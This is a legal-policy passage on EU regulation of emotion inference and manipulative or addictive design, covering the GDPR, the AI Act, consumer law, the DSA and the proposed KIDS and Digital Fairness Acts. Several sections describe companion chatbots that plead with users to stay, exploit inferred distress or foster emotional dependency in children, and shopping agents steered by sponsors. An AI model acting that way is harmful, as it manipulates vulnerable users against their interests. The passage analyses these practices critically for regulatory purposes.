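A companion app that pleads with a user to stay needs some idea of how the user feels. The AI Act's manipulation bans apply only if the plea distorts the user's behaviour and significant harm is at least likely, but other rules apply as soon as the company infers the user's feelings. The AI Act bans employers and schools from inferring emotions from faces, voices and other bodily signals. In most other settings, the main limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. It rarely forbids such an inference outright, but it requires a company to have a legal basis for making it.

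### When a guess about someone's mood is personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate's script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. A label such as "angry" on a recorded call is an assessment of the caller, so it is personal data even if the caller was calm.

Emotion data is personal data if it can be traced to an individual, though companies sometimes argue that theirs is anonymous. Budapest Bank told the Hungarian data protection authority that its call-analysis software stored no identifiable data. The authority disagreed because the bank could link each call's unique number to a customer, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). By contrast, if a film studio averages the emotional responses of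 100 people watching a trailer, the average stops being personal data once nobody can trace it back to individual viewers, although the recordings behind it were personal data.

A private company that infers emotions can realistically claim three of the six legal bases in the GDPR. The first is that it needs the inference to provide a service the person asked for. This basis might cover a mood diary, but not a shop, which can sell its goods without knowing how the customer feels. The second is that the company has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and has checked that the person's interests do not outweigh it. The third is consent.

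### Why emotions lack special protection

Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. It does not list emotion. Most of the categories come from a 1995 directive and a 1981 Council of Europe convention, and they are mainly lasting facts that have been grounds for persecution or discrimination, unlike a passing mood. Analysing a voice for anger does not count as biometric processing under Article 9 unless the company also uses the voice to identify the speaker.

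Article 9 bans companies from processing the data it lists unless an exception applies. For most businesses, the only useful exception is explicit consent, so a legitimate interest is not enough.

Some inferred emotions still qualify as health data, which includes data about mental health. The label "probably depressed" clearly qualifies, while "annoyed about the overdraft fee" does not. A companion app that records a user's low mood every evening for three months is a harder case, because anyone who read the log could suspect depression even if the app never uses the word.

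The Court of Justice's reading of Article 9 suggests that such a log is health data. In 2022 the Court ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online (Case C-184/20). A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list, but the Court held that Article 9 applied because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the name. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else. A company therefore can't avoid Article 9 just by showing that its deduction might be wrong.

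The Court has not settled how probable a deduction must be for Article 9 to apply. If any weak hint about health were enough, the article would cover most shopping and nearly all conversation. Three months of low mood scores probably reveal enough about a person's health to be covered, but one angry phone call reveals almost nothing about it.

### Objections, automated decisions and consent

People can object to profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must always stop. But they can use this right only if they know about the profiling.

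Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job applicant would count, but choosing which advertisement to show usually would not. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer could not avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the software's mood scores suggested. Exceptions include explicit consent.

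Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, considers that employees can rarely consent freely because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Consumers can refuse more easily, but they usually decide when they sign up, before they know what the company will infer. Someone who accepts "personalised offers" in January can't foresee that in June the app will detect their distress over a divorce and time an offer to it. Even if they reasoned well when they agreed, the offer arrives when distress is impairing their judgement. The GDPR also requires processing to be fair, whatever its legal basis. A regulator could use that requirement against such an offer, though "fair" is a vague standard.

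### Budapest Bank and the angry callers

In February 2022, the Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) over software that estimated how callers felt. The authority summarised the case in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Every night, the software found keywords in new recordings of customer service calls and guessed the callers' emotional state. It then listed customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose from the list whom to call back. According to Lewis Silkin, the software also analysed silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone, and the investigation covered its use from May 2018 to September 2021.

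The bank had a fairly benign purpose, which was to call unhappy customers and find out what was wrong. But it had not told callers about the analysis, saying this would make the introduction to each call too long, and it had no technical way to let them object. In its own impact assessment, the bank had found a high risk to people's rights but proposed nothing to reduce it. The authority also classed calls meant to retain customers as marketing, which gave callers an absolute right to object.

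The software's poor accuracy also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that the authority found the software predicted emotions badly, and considered such analysis acceptable only in rare situations, such as some treatment of patients. Because inaccurate software can't justify much intrusion, a more accurate system would pass this part of the test more easily, even though a company needs a correct reading to exploit someone's distress.

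Lawyers have read the decision differently. DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022) reports that the authority considered free, informed consent the only possible legal basis for analysing emotions in voices. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the authority only "hinted" at this and did not rule AI analysis of customer calls unlawful in itself. The authority's order fits both accounts, because it required the bank to stop analysing emotions but allowed the rest of the call analysis to continue if the bank made it comply with the GDPR.

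Lewis Silkin also reports that the authority found automated decision-making even though employees chose whom to call, and calls that finding questionable. The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores makes the finding less surprising. But the authority did not list Article 22 among the provisions infringed, so the case is weak evidence of how far that article restricts emotion inference.

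### Replika and the limits of a privacy case

Luka, a US company, presents its companion app Replika as able to improve users' mood and reduce anxiety. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined it €5 million in April 2025. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes three failings on the day of the original order:

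- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including the development of its language model.
- Its privacy policy was available only in English, did not explain how long Luka kept data, and misled users about automated decisions and transfers to the United States.
- The app was for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not block users who said they were under 18.

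Luka has since added an age check, but it was still inadequate in April 2025. A child who registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app.

The Garante did not decide whether Replika could lawfully infer users' emotions. It cited Article 9 in its 2023 order but not in the later charges. Luka argued that users explicitly consent to the use of sensitive information by volunteering it. This is hard to accept, because explicit consent means agreeing to a stated use of the data, and someone who tells a companion about their depression is probably looking for comfort. Luka also denied profiling its users. It collected their ratings of conversations as "happy", "neutral" or "sad", along with short extracts, to improve the model, but said it first removed anything that identified users.

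These questions may come up again. In a May 2025 press release, *AI*, the Garante announced a second investigation, into how Luka develops and trains the model. Luka has also appealed against the fine.

A March 2026 ruling about another chatbot may be relevant to that appeal. A court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, and according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural question, whether the Italian authority was competent to act in a cross-border case. Luka has raised a similar objection, claiming a base in the Netherlands that would have put the Dutch authority in charge. Its argument looks weak because the Garante found that Luka had not given even a name or address for the Dutch business.

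### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Like the manipulation bans, it has applied since February 2025, but unlike them, it doesn't require an authority to prove manipulation or harm.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, legislators gave two reasons for the ban: emotion inference has a weak scientific basis, and workers and students have little power to refuse it. The first reason would support a ban everywhere. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had recommended a general ban with exceptions for uses such as health and research. Legislators instead limited the ban to workplaces and education, where the second reason also applies.

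The European Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly, so the ban also covers recruitment and admissions, but it interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers uses such as therapy with a certified medical device, and monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not qualify. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. Employers can detect tiredness or pain, which the Act treats as physical states. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that they can even use software that detects a smile, but not software that infers from it that someone is happy.

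The most important limit is that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention this limit, but the Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. An employer therefore breaks the ban by inferring frustration from a worker's voice, but not by inferring it from the text of their emails.

Under the GDPR, data is "biometric" only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission applies the AI Act's definition to the ban. However, Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court applied the GDPR's condition, the ban would not cover systems that read expressions or voices but cannot identify anyone.

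It is also unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. An employer who used workers' faces on video calls to predict who would resign might argue that this was legal. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. That seems the better reading when software infers the intention from an emotion it has detected.

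Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, document and test their systems, and make human oversight possible. The amending law that took effect in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's main specific protection is the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, which does not give them a right to refuse it.

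### Four uses compared

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to four uses of emotion inference.

| Use | AI Act's emotion rules | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre scores staff by voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Very hard to justify |
| Call centre scores customers by voice | Legal if customers are told; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Probably needs consent |
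| Chatbot infers mood from text | None apply | Needs a legal basis, and usually explicit consent if the mood reveals something about health |
| Company chooses advertisements using text conversations with a chatbot | None apply | Needs consent, which must be explicit for Article 9 data |

If the software that monitored MetLife's call centre workers were used in the EU, its coffee cup icon for agents who sounded tired would probably be legal under the AI Act, because tiredness is a physical state. Its heart icon for agents who did not sound empathetic enough would probably be banned, because the Commission treats attitudes as emotions under the ban. An employer could avoid the ban by scoring transcripts instead of voices, but the GDPR would still apply, and software that evaluates workers' performance is high-risk under a separate heading of the Act.

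CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists scoring customers' voices among the Commission's examples of practices that Article 5(1)(f) does not ban. But every call also contains an employee's voice. The Commission wants companies to ensure they are not tracking employees, so a call centre would need to separate the two speakers and analyse only the customer.

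When a chatbot infers mood from text, the AI Act requires only that people know they are talking to an AI, unless the chatbot also manipulates them in a banned way. If the same chatbot infers mood from tone of voice, it counts as an emotion recognition system, and the notice and high-risk rules apply. This distinction fits the evidence on accuracy poorly, since El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest that what people tell a companion may reveal more than how they sound.

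Meta already uses chatbot conversations for advertising in many countries. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements they see. At launch, the policy did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. These exclusions closely follow the Article 9 list, so they do not clearly cover a user who writes about grief, loneliness or a break-up.

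If Meta introduced the policy in the EU, it would almost certainly need users' consent. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice largely ruled out contract and legitimate interests as legal bases for personalised advertising. Under the reasoning in C-184/20, Article 9 could also cover more than the subjects Meta excludes. For example, weeks of messages about sleeplessness and hopelessness would reveal something about a user's health even if the user never mentioned it. The Digital Services Act separately limits advertising based on profiling.

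### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposed definition, information could be personal data only for a company able to identify the person. A software supplier that held only Budapest Bank's call numbers and anger scores might then have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it, though the bank could not have.

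Member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition. An earlier Council draft had also dropped the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights organisation.

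The governments do support new exceptions for sensitive data, including one for training AI. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's version would cover developers who end up with Article 9 data without aiming to process it, provided they take suitable precautions. This would help companies that train models on conversations with AI companions, where users often mention their mental health, but it should not help a company that deliberately looks for signs of depression in order to sell something.

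The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by 22 October, and negotiations on a final text can't begin until it does. For now, the existing GDPR applies.

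## How far do European consumer and platform rules cover manipulative and addictive design?

The GDPR may allow a retailer to remember that a customer has lost a job, for instance if the customer agreed to a saved chat history. Other EU laws limit how the retailer can use that knowledge. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 covers misleading and aggressive selling, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) adds rules for online platforms. Both are in force. The European Commission also proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, but neither is law yet.

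### Unfair selling without serious harm

The UCPD applies before, during and after a sale, and to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes in its introduction. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Other practices are unfair if they are misleading or aggressive, or if they fail a general test. A trader fails the general test if two things are true:

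- The practice falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and honesty that customers can expect in that trade.
- It is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour materially, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a different one.

Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, none of this requires significant harm, so it doesn't matter that the chatbot's insurance policy costs only €80. When authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and losing a job could well qualify.

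The authority would also have to show harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure. A retailer that remembers a customer's private troubles, and can test which messages work on people with similar troubles, arguably has such power, although it could reply that the customer is free to close the chat window.

A shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor is an easier case, because hiding the commercial purpose of a practice is misleading if it is likely to change what people decide. The annex also bans paid placement in search results unless the trader clearly discloses the payment, and this probably covers a chatbot's ranked suggestions. However, a clear label would usually satisfy these rules, and in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change what people chose.

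The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers only practices that affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay or cancel. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interpreted this broadly to include a decision to keep using a service or scrolling through a feed. Under that interpretation, the directive could apply when a companion app shows messages urging a user to stay, even if it isn't selling anything at that moment. The guidance is not binding, so a court could disagree.

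### How careful is the average consumer?

The Court of Justice describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Read literally, this describes someone who would rarely believe a fake countdown or watch clips late into the night, so a company could argue that anyone who did was unusually careless. If a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities can apply a more protective standard based on an average member of that group.

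The Court clarified the average-consumer standard in November 2024 (Case C-646/22). Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority fined it for an aggressive practice because the presentation could make borrowers think they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. An Italian court then asked whether the average consumer is a rational economic actor or someone whose rationality has limits.

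The Court kept its description of the average consumer, but held that cognitive biases may impair even that person's decisions. An authority must still show that a bias would materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour in the particular situation. The Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always an aggressive practice.

After this ruling, a company can no longer rebut experimental evidence simply by saying that the law assumes rational customers. An authority can support its claims about ordinary people with results such as Chan and colleagues' on how a post's position affects whether people choose it. But it still has to build a separate case for each design, which takes time and expertise.

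Existing law has not stopped dark patterns, the interface designs that deceive or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Consumer authorities checked 399 online shops in 2022 and found at least one dark pattern on 148. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, accepts in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that consumer law often prohibits such designs already, but argues that making regulators prove unfairness case by case has achieved little.

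### Feeds, advertisements and dark patterns on platforms

The DSA has applied to all online platforms since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies. A platform is a service that stores users' material and shares it with the public, such as a social network or an online marketplace. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have extra duties.

| DSA article | Applies to | Requirement |
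|---|---|---|
| 25 | Platforms | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions |
| 26(3) | Platforms | No advertising based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions |
| 27 | Platforms | Explain the main factors that determine what a feed recommends, and any options for changing them |
| 28 | Platforms open to minors | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and show no profile-based advertising to users who are, with reasonable certainty, minors |
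| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, minors, and physical and mental well-being |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling |

Most of these rules probably do not cover companion apps, because a private conversation with a chatbot does not spread anything to the public. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, though parts of the DSA, the AI Act and the GDPR might apply.

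Article 25's ban on manipulative interfaces does not apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers (Article 25(2)). If a marketplace hides the "no thanks" button for a paid membership, consumer law applies instead, because this is a commercial practice. A misleading request for consent to tracking falls under the GDPR. Article 25 still covers designs that mislead users about other things. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue tick misled users about whether X had verified who was behind an account.

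The exclusion has the awkward effect of narrowing the DSA's own ban as consumer law expands. If continuing to scroll is a transactional decision, as the Commission's guidance suggests, then a design that keeps people scrolling falls under the UCPD and is therefore outside Article 25.

The feed option in Article 38 also offers limited protection. A platform can keep its profiled feed as the default. The alternative must not use profiling, but it can still rank posts by engagement, for example by showing everyone in a country the posts that attract the most replies. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that switching to the alternative does not undo the effects the profiled feed has already had.

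The advertising rules protect people according to the type of data used, and mood is not a protected type. A platform could therefore show an adult a loan advertisement because they seemed sad, as long as the inference revealed nothing about their health. The platform might have trouble proving this, because the Court of Justice interprets sensitive data broadly.

### The case against TikTok

The systemic-risk rules suit addictive design better than Article 25 does, because they require platforms to look for risks before anyone has proved harm. The Commission used them against TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. It opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

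The case about TikTok's main app has been slower. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and in February 2026 issued preliminary findings that TikTok breached the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. The Commission thinks TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, and ignored signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also found that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

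The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommender system. TikTok has rejected the Commission's findings as false. The findings were still preliminary in late September, when *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) described the case. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

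The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly or did too little to reduce it, but not that the app's users are clinically addicted. That is much easier than proving that autoplay caused a particular teenager's depression. However, the outcome then depends on what counts as reasonable mitigation, and no final decision has yet settled that for addictive design.

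The DSA's protection of minors is similarly open-ended, since Article 28 requires a "high level" of safety without defining it. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls the provision very vague and considers that the Commission only made its expectations clear in its guidelines of summer 2025. The guidelines' recommendations include making minors' accounts private by default and switching off features that contribute to excessive use. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said that the guidelines also cover safeguards on some AI features and commercial practices that may lead to addictive behaviour. A platform can depart from the guidelines if it protects minors well enough in some other way.

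### The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

On 11 November 2026 the Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100. It would repeal the UCPD and move its main rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, replacing 27 national versions. It would also add a chapter of new rules on digital services. Under the proposed Article 5, breaking any of these new rules would automatically be unfair, so an authority would not have to apply the general test.

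Proposed Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including companion app providers and small shops. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) concludes that this would close the gap left by Article 25(2).

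The proposal would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last ban might apply to an AI companion that pleads with users to stay whenever they say goodbye, if leaving a conversation counts as a decision.

The Commission could add patterns to this list through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that Parliament and the member states have given it. Today only a new law can change the UCPD's list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power and want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. But the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a power to decide what is illegal in all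 circumstances comes close to that limit.

The draft would settle two questions that the UCPD leaves to interpretation. It states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, so a company could not defend a manipulative plea by arguing that nobody bought anything. It also extends vulnerability beyond fixed traits to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A bereavement would probably qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. However, a court might not consider an ordinary lonely evening grave enough.

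### Advertising, prices and AI agents

Proposed Article 12 would prohibit profile-based advertising if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data. In substance, this would extend the DSA's advertising rules to traders that are not platforms. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits this ban.

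The omission matters most for emotional profiling. A lender that timed a loan advertisement to an adult's distress over a divorce would not clearly break Article 12. An authority could still use the general test or the rules on aggressive practices, but it would have to prove the effect on the consumer's decision, a burden that specific bans are meant to remove.

Proposed Article 13 would separately ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, which is sensible because a duty to identify vulnerable people would require more emotional profiling.

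But "reasonable certainty" is poorly suited to profiling, because a profile, like the distress detector on a messaging app, can be profitable even if it is wrong about most of the people it flags. A company that charged everyone it flagged more could truthfully say it was not certain that any one of them was distressed, while still profiting from the distress of those it had identified correctly.

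The proposal also addresses AI agents that act on a consumer's behalf. Sibony and colleagues want more time to consider whether it would protect consumers well in this area. Unfair-practices law has always dealt with influence on people, but if someone asks an agent to find and buy a laptop, a misleading product page may deceive only the agent, and the buyer may never see it. The agent's provider might also take money to favour one brand. Effective rules would have to cover both sellers who manipulate the agent and providers who let sponsors influence it.

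### Is an off switch enough?

"Addictive design" had no official legal definition in August 2025, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) noted. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in binding provisions. The Digital Fairness Act proposal applies it to features that may encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and some interactions with AI.

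For these features, proposed Article 17 would mainly require an off switch. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted to opt in to such features. The respondents were not a random sample, though, and the figure excludes those who opposed any action.

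The choice of default matters because many people never change their settings. Suppose that 70 of 100 users would rather not have autoplay, 30 want it, and one user in ten ever adjusts a setting. Turning autoplay on by default leaves 63 people with a feature they do not want, while turning it off leaves 27 without one they would like. Off is the better default here, but on would be better if most users wanted autoplay, so the Commission needs good evidence about preferences. It could have platforms randomly assign new users to each default and ask them a month later which they would keep.

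The Commission's argument has some merit. People enjoy a feed that keeps playing, and a company whose features were off by default would probably pester users to turn them on. Domínguez de Olazábal herself warns that inconvenient controls could irritate users so much that politicians weaken the rules, as happened with cookie banners. Proposed Article 29 would help a little, because it bans interface designs that undermine compliance and should therefore stop a company from hiding the off switch deep in its menus.

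Companies could also use an off switch as a legal excuse. Some features that Article 17 covers might already be manipulative under Article 10, and Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that offering an off switch does not make them lawful. This seems right, since a shop assistant who frightens a customer into buying insurance is still at fault even if the customer could have left.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. Its criticism of the word "addiction" is fair, since Anderson and Wood's survey suggests that few users are at risk of clinical addiction.

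The proposal can be justified without a clinical disorder, though. A feature that makes people use an app more than they want takes up time they would rather spend on other things, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment suggests that such unwanted use is common. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. Legislators could answer ITIF by defining excessive use as use beyond what people would choose on reflection. Researchers can measure such use, and the definition would exclude reading a novel that people are glad they finished.

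### Stricter rules for children

The proposed KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, would go further than an off switch, but only for minors. The table compares how the two proposals would treat similar features.

| Feature | Adults, under the proposed Digital Fairness Act | Minors, under the proposed KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and endless feeds | Mainly an off switch | No design likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use, including feeds without meaningful breaks |
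| Pressure to return every day | Mainly an off switch for features such as streaks | Same ban, including on systems that take away benefits from users who stay away |
| Chatbots that act like friends | Mainly an off switch for some AI interactions | No features likely to create emotional dependencies |

Children under 13 would generally not be allowed their own social media or video-sharing accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use only a limited account that a parent sets up and supervises, and from 15 they could open an account themselves. These age limits have attracted most of the publicity, but the design rules would matter more for addressing manipulation because they would protect everyone up to 18.

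The sharp line at 18 is hard to defend on the evidence about chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' study, relationship-seeking chatbots made signs of dependency more common among participants, who were adults. An adult can reasonably choose a companion that a 12-year-old should not have, so age justifies some difference, but it does not explain why an adult should have only an off switch against a chatbot that acts upset when they leave.

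Some adults would benefit from the children's rules. Galissaire explains that these apply unless the provider has used age checks to establish that the user is over 18. Adults who refused a check would therefore get the safer version, and might have to give up some privacy to prove their age if they wanted a more intimate companion.

### When does attachment become dependency?

Proposed Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small companies, monitor them afterwards. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise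 les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

This approach would avoid the AI Act's requirement of significant harm, and it addresses conversations that look harmless individually. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. Each message is kind, but over several months the child may rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

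However, the proposal does not define the line between attachment and dependency. Roeingh suggests that regular use becomes reliance when a chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from human relationships. An authority could test for all three behaviours with simulated users. Using them as the legal standard would be clearer than asking a company to predict a child's emotional state.

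A test that checks only for forbidden replies would miss a chatbot that creates dependency through constant warmth. Kirk and colleagues' sign of dependency, in which users grow sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, could help to detect this. But that sign appears only after weeks of use, and it would be unethical to expose children to a suspected risk just to see whether they became dependent. A provider could instead compare a warm version with a slightly less warm one among existing users, and stop the trial if signs of dependency increased.

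Roeingh also criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing how companies train their models, since training can make a chatbot agreeable and seemingly affectionate. This omission may matter less than it appears, because the proposed duty covers a system's behaviour. If a chatbot became clingy, the provider would have to change the training or block the behaviour, even if nobody had designed the chatbot to act that way.

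### Remembering a child in distress

The proposed Article 14(1)(b) would generally stop these chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. In recital 32, the Commission reasons that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory also contributes much to making a chatbot feel like a friend, for example when it asks a child about yesterday's argument with a classmate.

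But it can be dangerous for a chatbot to forget earlier conversations. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and writes on Tuesday that they have given away their favourite things, a chatbot with no record of Monday's conversation may praise their generosity. The proposal therefore makes an exception that lets chatbots remember conversations where this is necessary for safety.

To decide which conversations to remember under the exception, the chatbot has to detect distress from text, which misses some cases and raises many false alarms. Storing only the flagged conversations would therefore miss some of the children at risk, while storing everything in case it became relevant would leave the limit with little effect. The stored data would also often concern a child's mental health, and the GDPR gives health data special protection.

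A narrower memory might avoid most of this. The system could keep a short warning that a child had mentioned suicide, use it only to respond more carefully and offer help, and delete it after a fixed period. The ordinary chatbot would not get the details, so it could not use them to seem closer to the child. Legislators could write that separation into Article 14 and let providers keep more information only if they showed that keeping it made children safer.

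### Overlapping laws and costs to business

If the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act became law, a feed shown to a 16-year-old could fall under both, as well as the DSA and the GDPR, and different authorities would enforce them. Galissaire reports that the KIDS Act would leave social media to the DSA's regulators and put chatbots under the AI Act's regulators, while data protection authorities would keep their role. Consumer authorities would apply the Digital Fairness Act.

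Industry groups argue that new rules would duplicate existing law. A year before the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that existing law already addressed manipulative design and addictive features, and that consumer law is based on principles so that it can adapt without constant revision. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar arguments in the consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The TikTok case partly supports these arguments, since the Commission is using existing law against autoplay and infinite scroll.

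The case also shows the weakness of relying on principles. More than two and a half years after opening it, the Commission had reached only preliminary findings on one app. The Commission's review of consumer law found that the principles were sound, but that gaps and legal uncertainty were hurting consumers and businesses. A specific ban can also reduce uncertainty for companies, which would no longer have to guess whether a court would find a fake notification unfair.

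The proposal would leave some duplication and could narrow the DSA further. References to the UCPD in other laws would become references to the new regulation. If that applies to the exclusion in Article 25(2), the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces would not apply wherever the Digital Fairness Act's much broader ban did. Consumer authorities would then handle most dark patterns on platforms, while DSA regulators would handle the systemic risks that the same designs create. Legislators should decide which authority leads before companies start contesting the question in court.

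Under a proposed enforcement reform, the Commission could investigate some widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would strengthen enforcement in large cases. Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that the Commission proposed this reform separately from the Digital Fairness Act on the same day, so adopting the Act alone might not be enough to introduce these powers.

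Smaller businesses have more reason to complain than the large platforms. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which is a short time for every online trader in the EU to check and redesign its interfaces. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that the children's rules could also burden companies whose services are not aimed at children. A longer deadline for small traders alone would ease the deadline problem. The largest platforms should not need the extra time, because they have had DSA duties for years and already employ the teams that test these designs.

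## What do the United States and other countries regulate?
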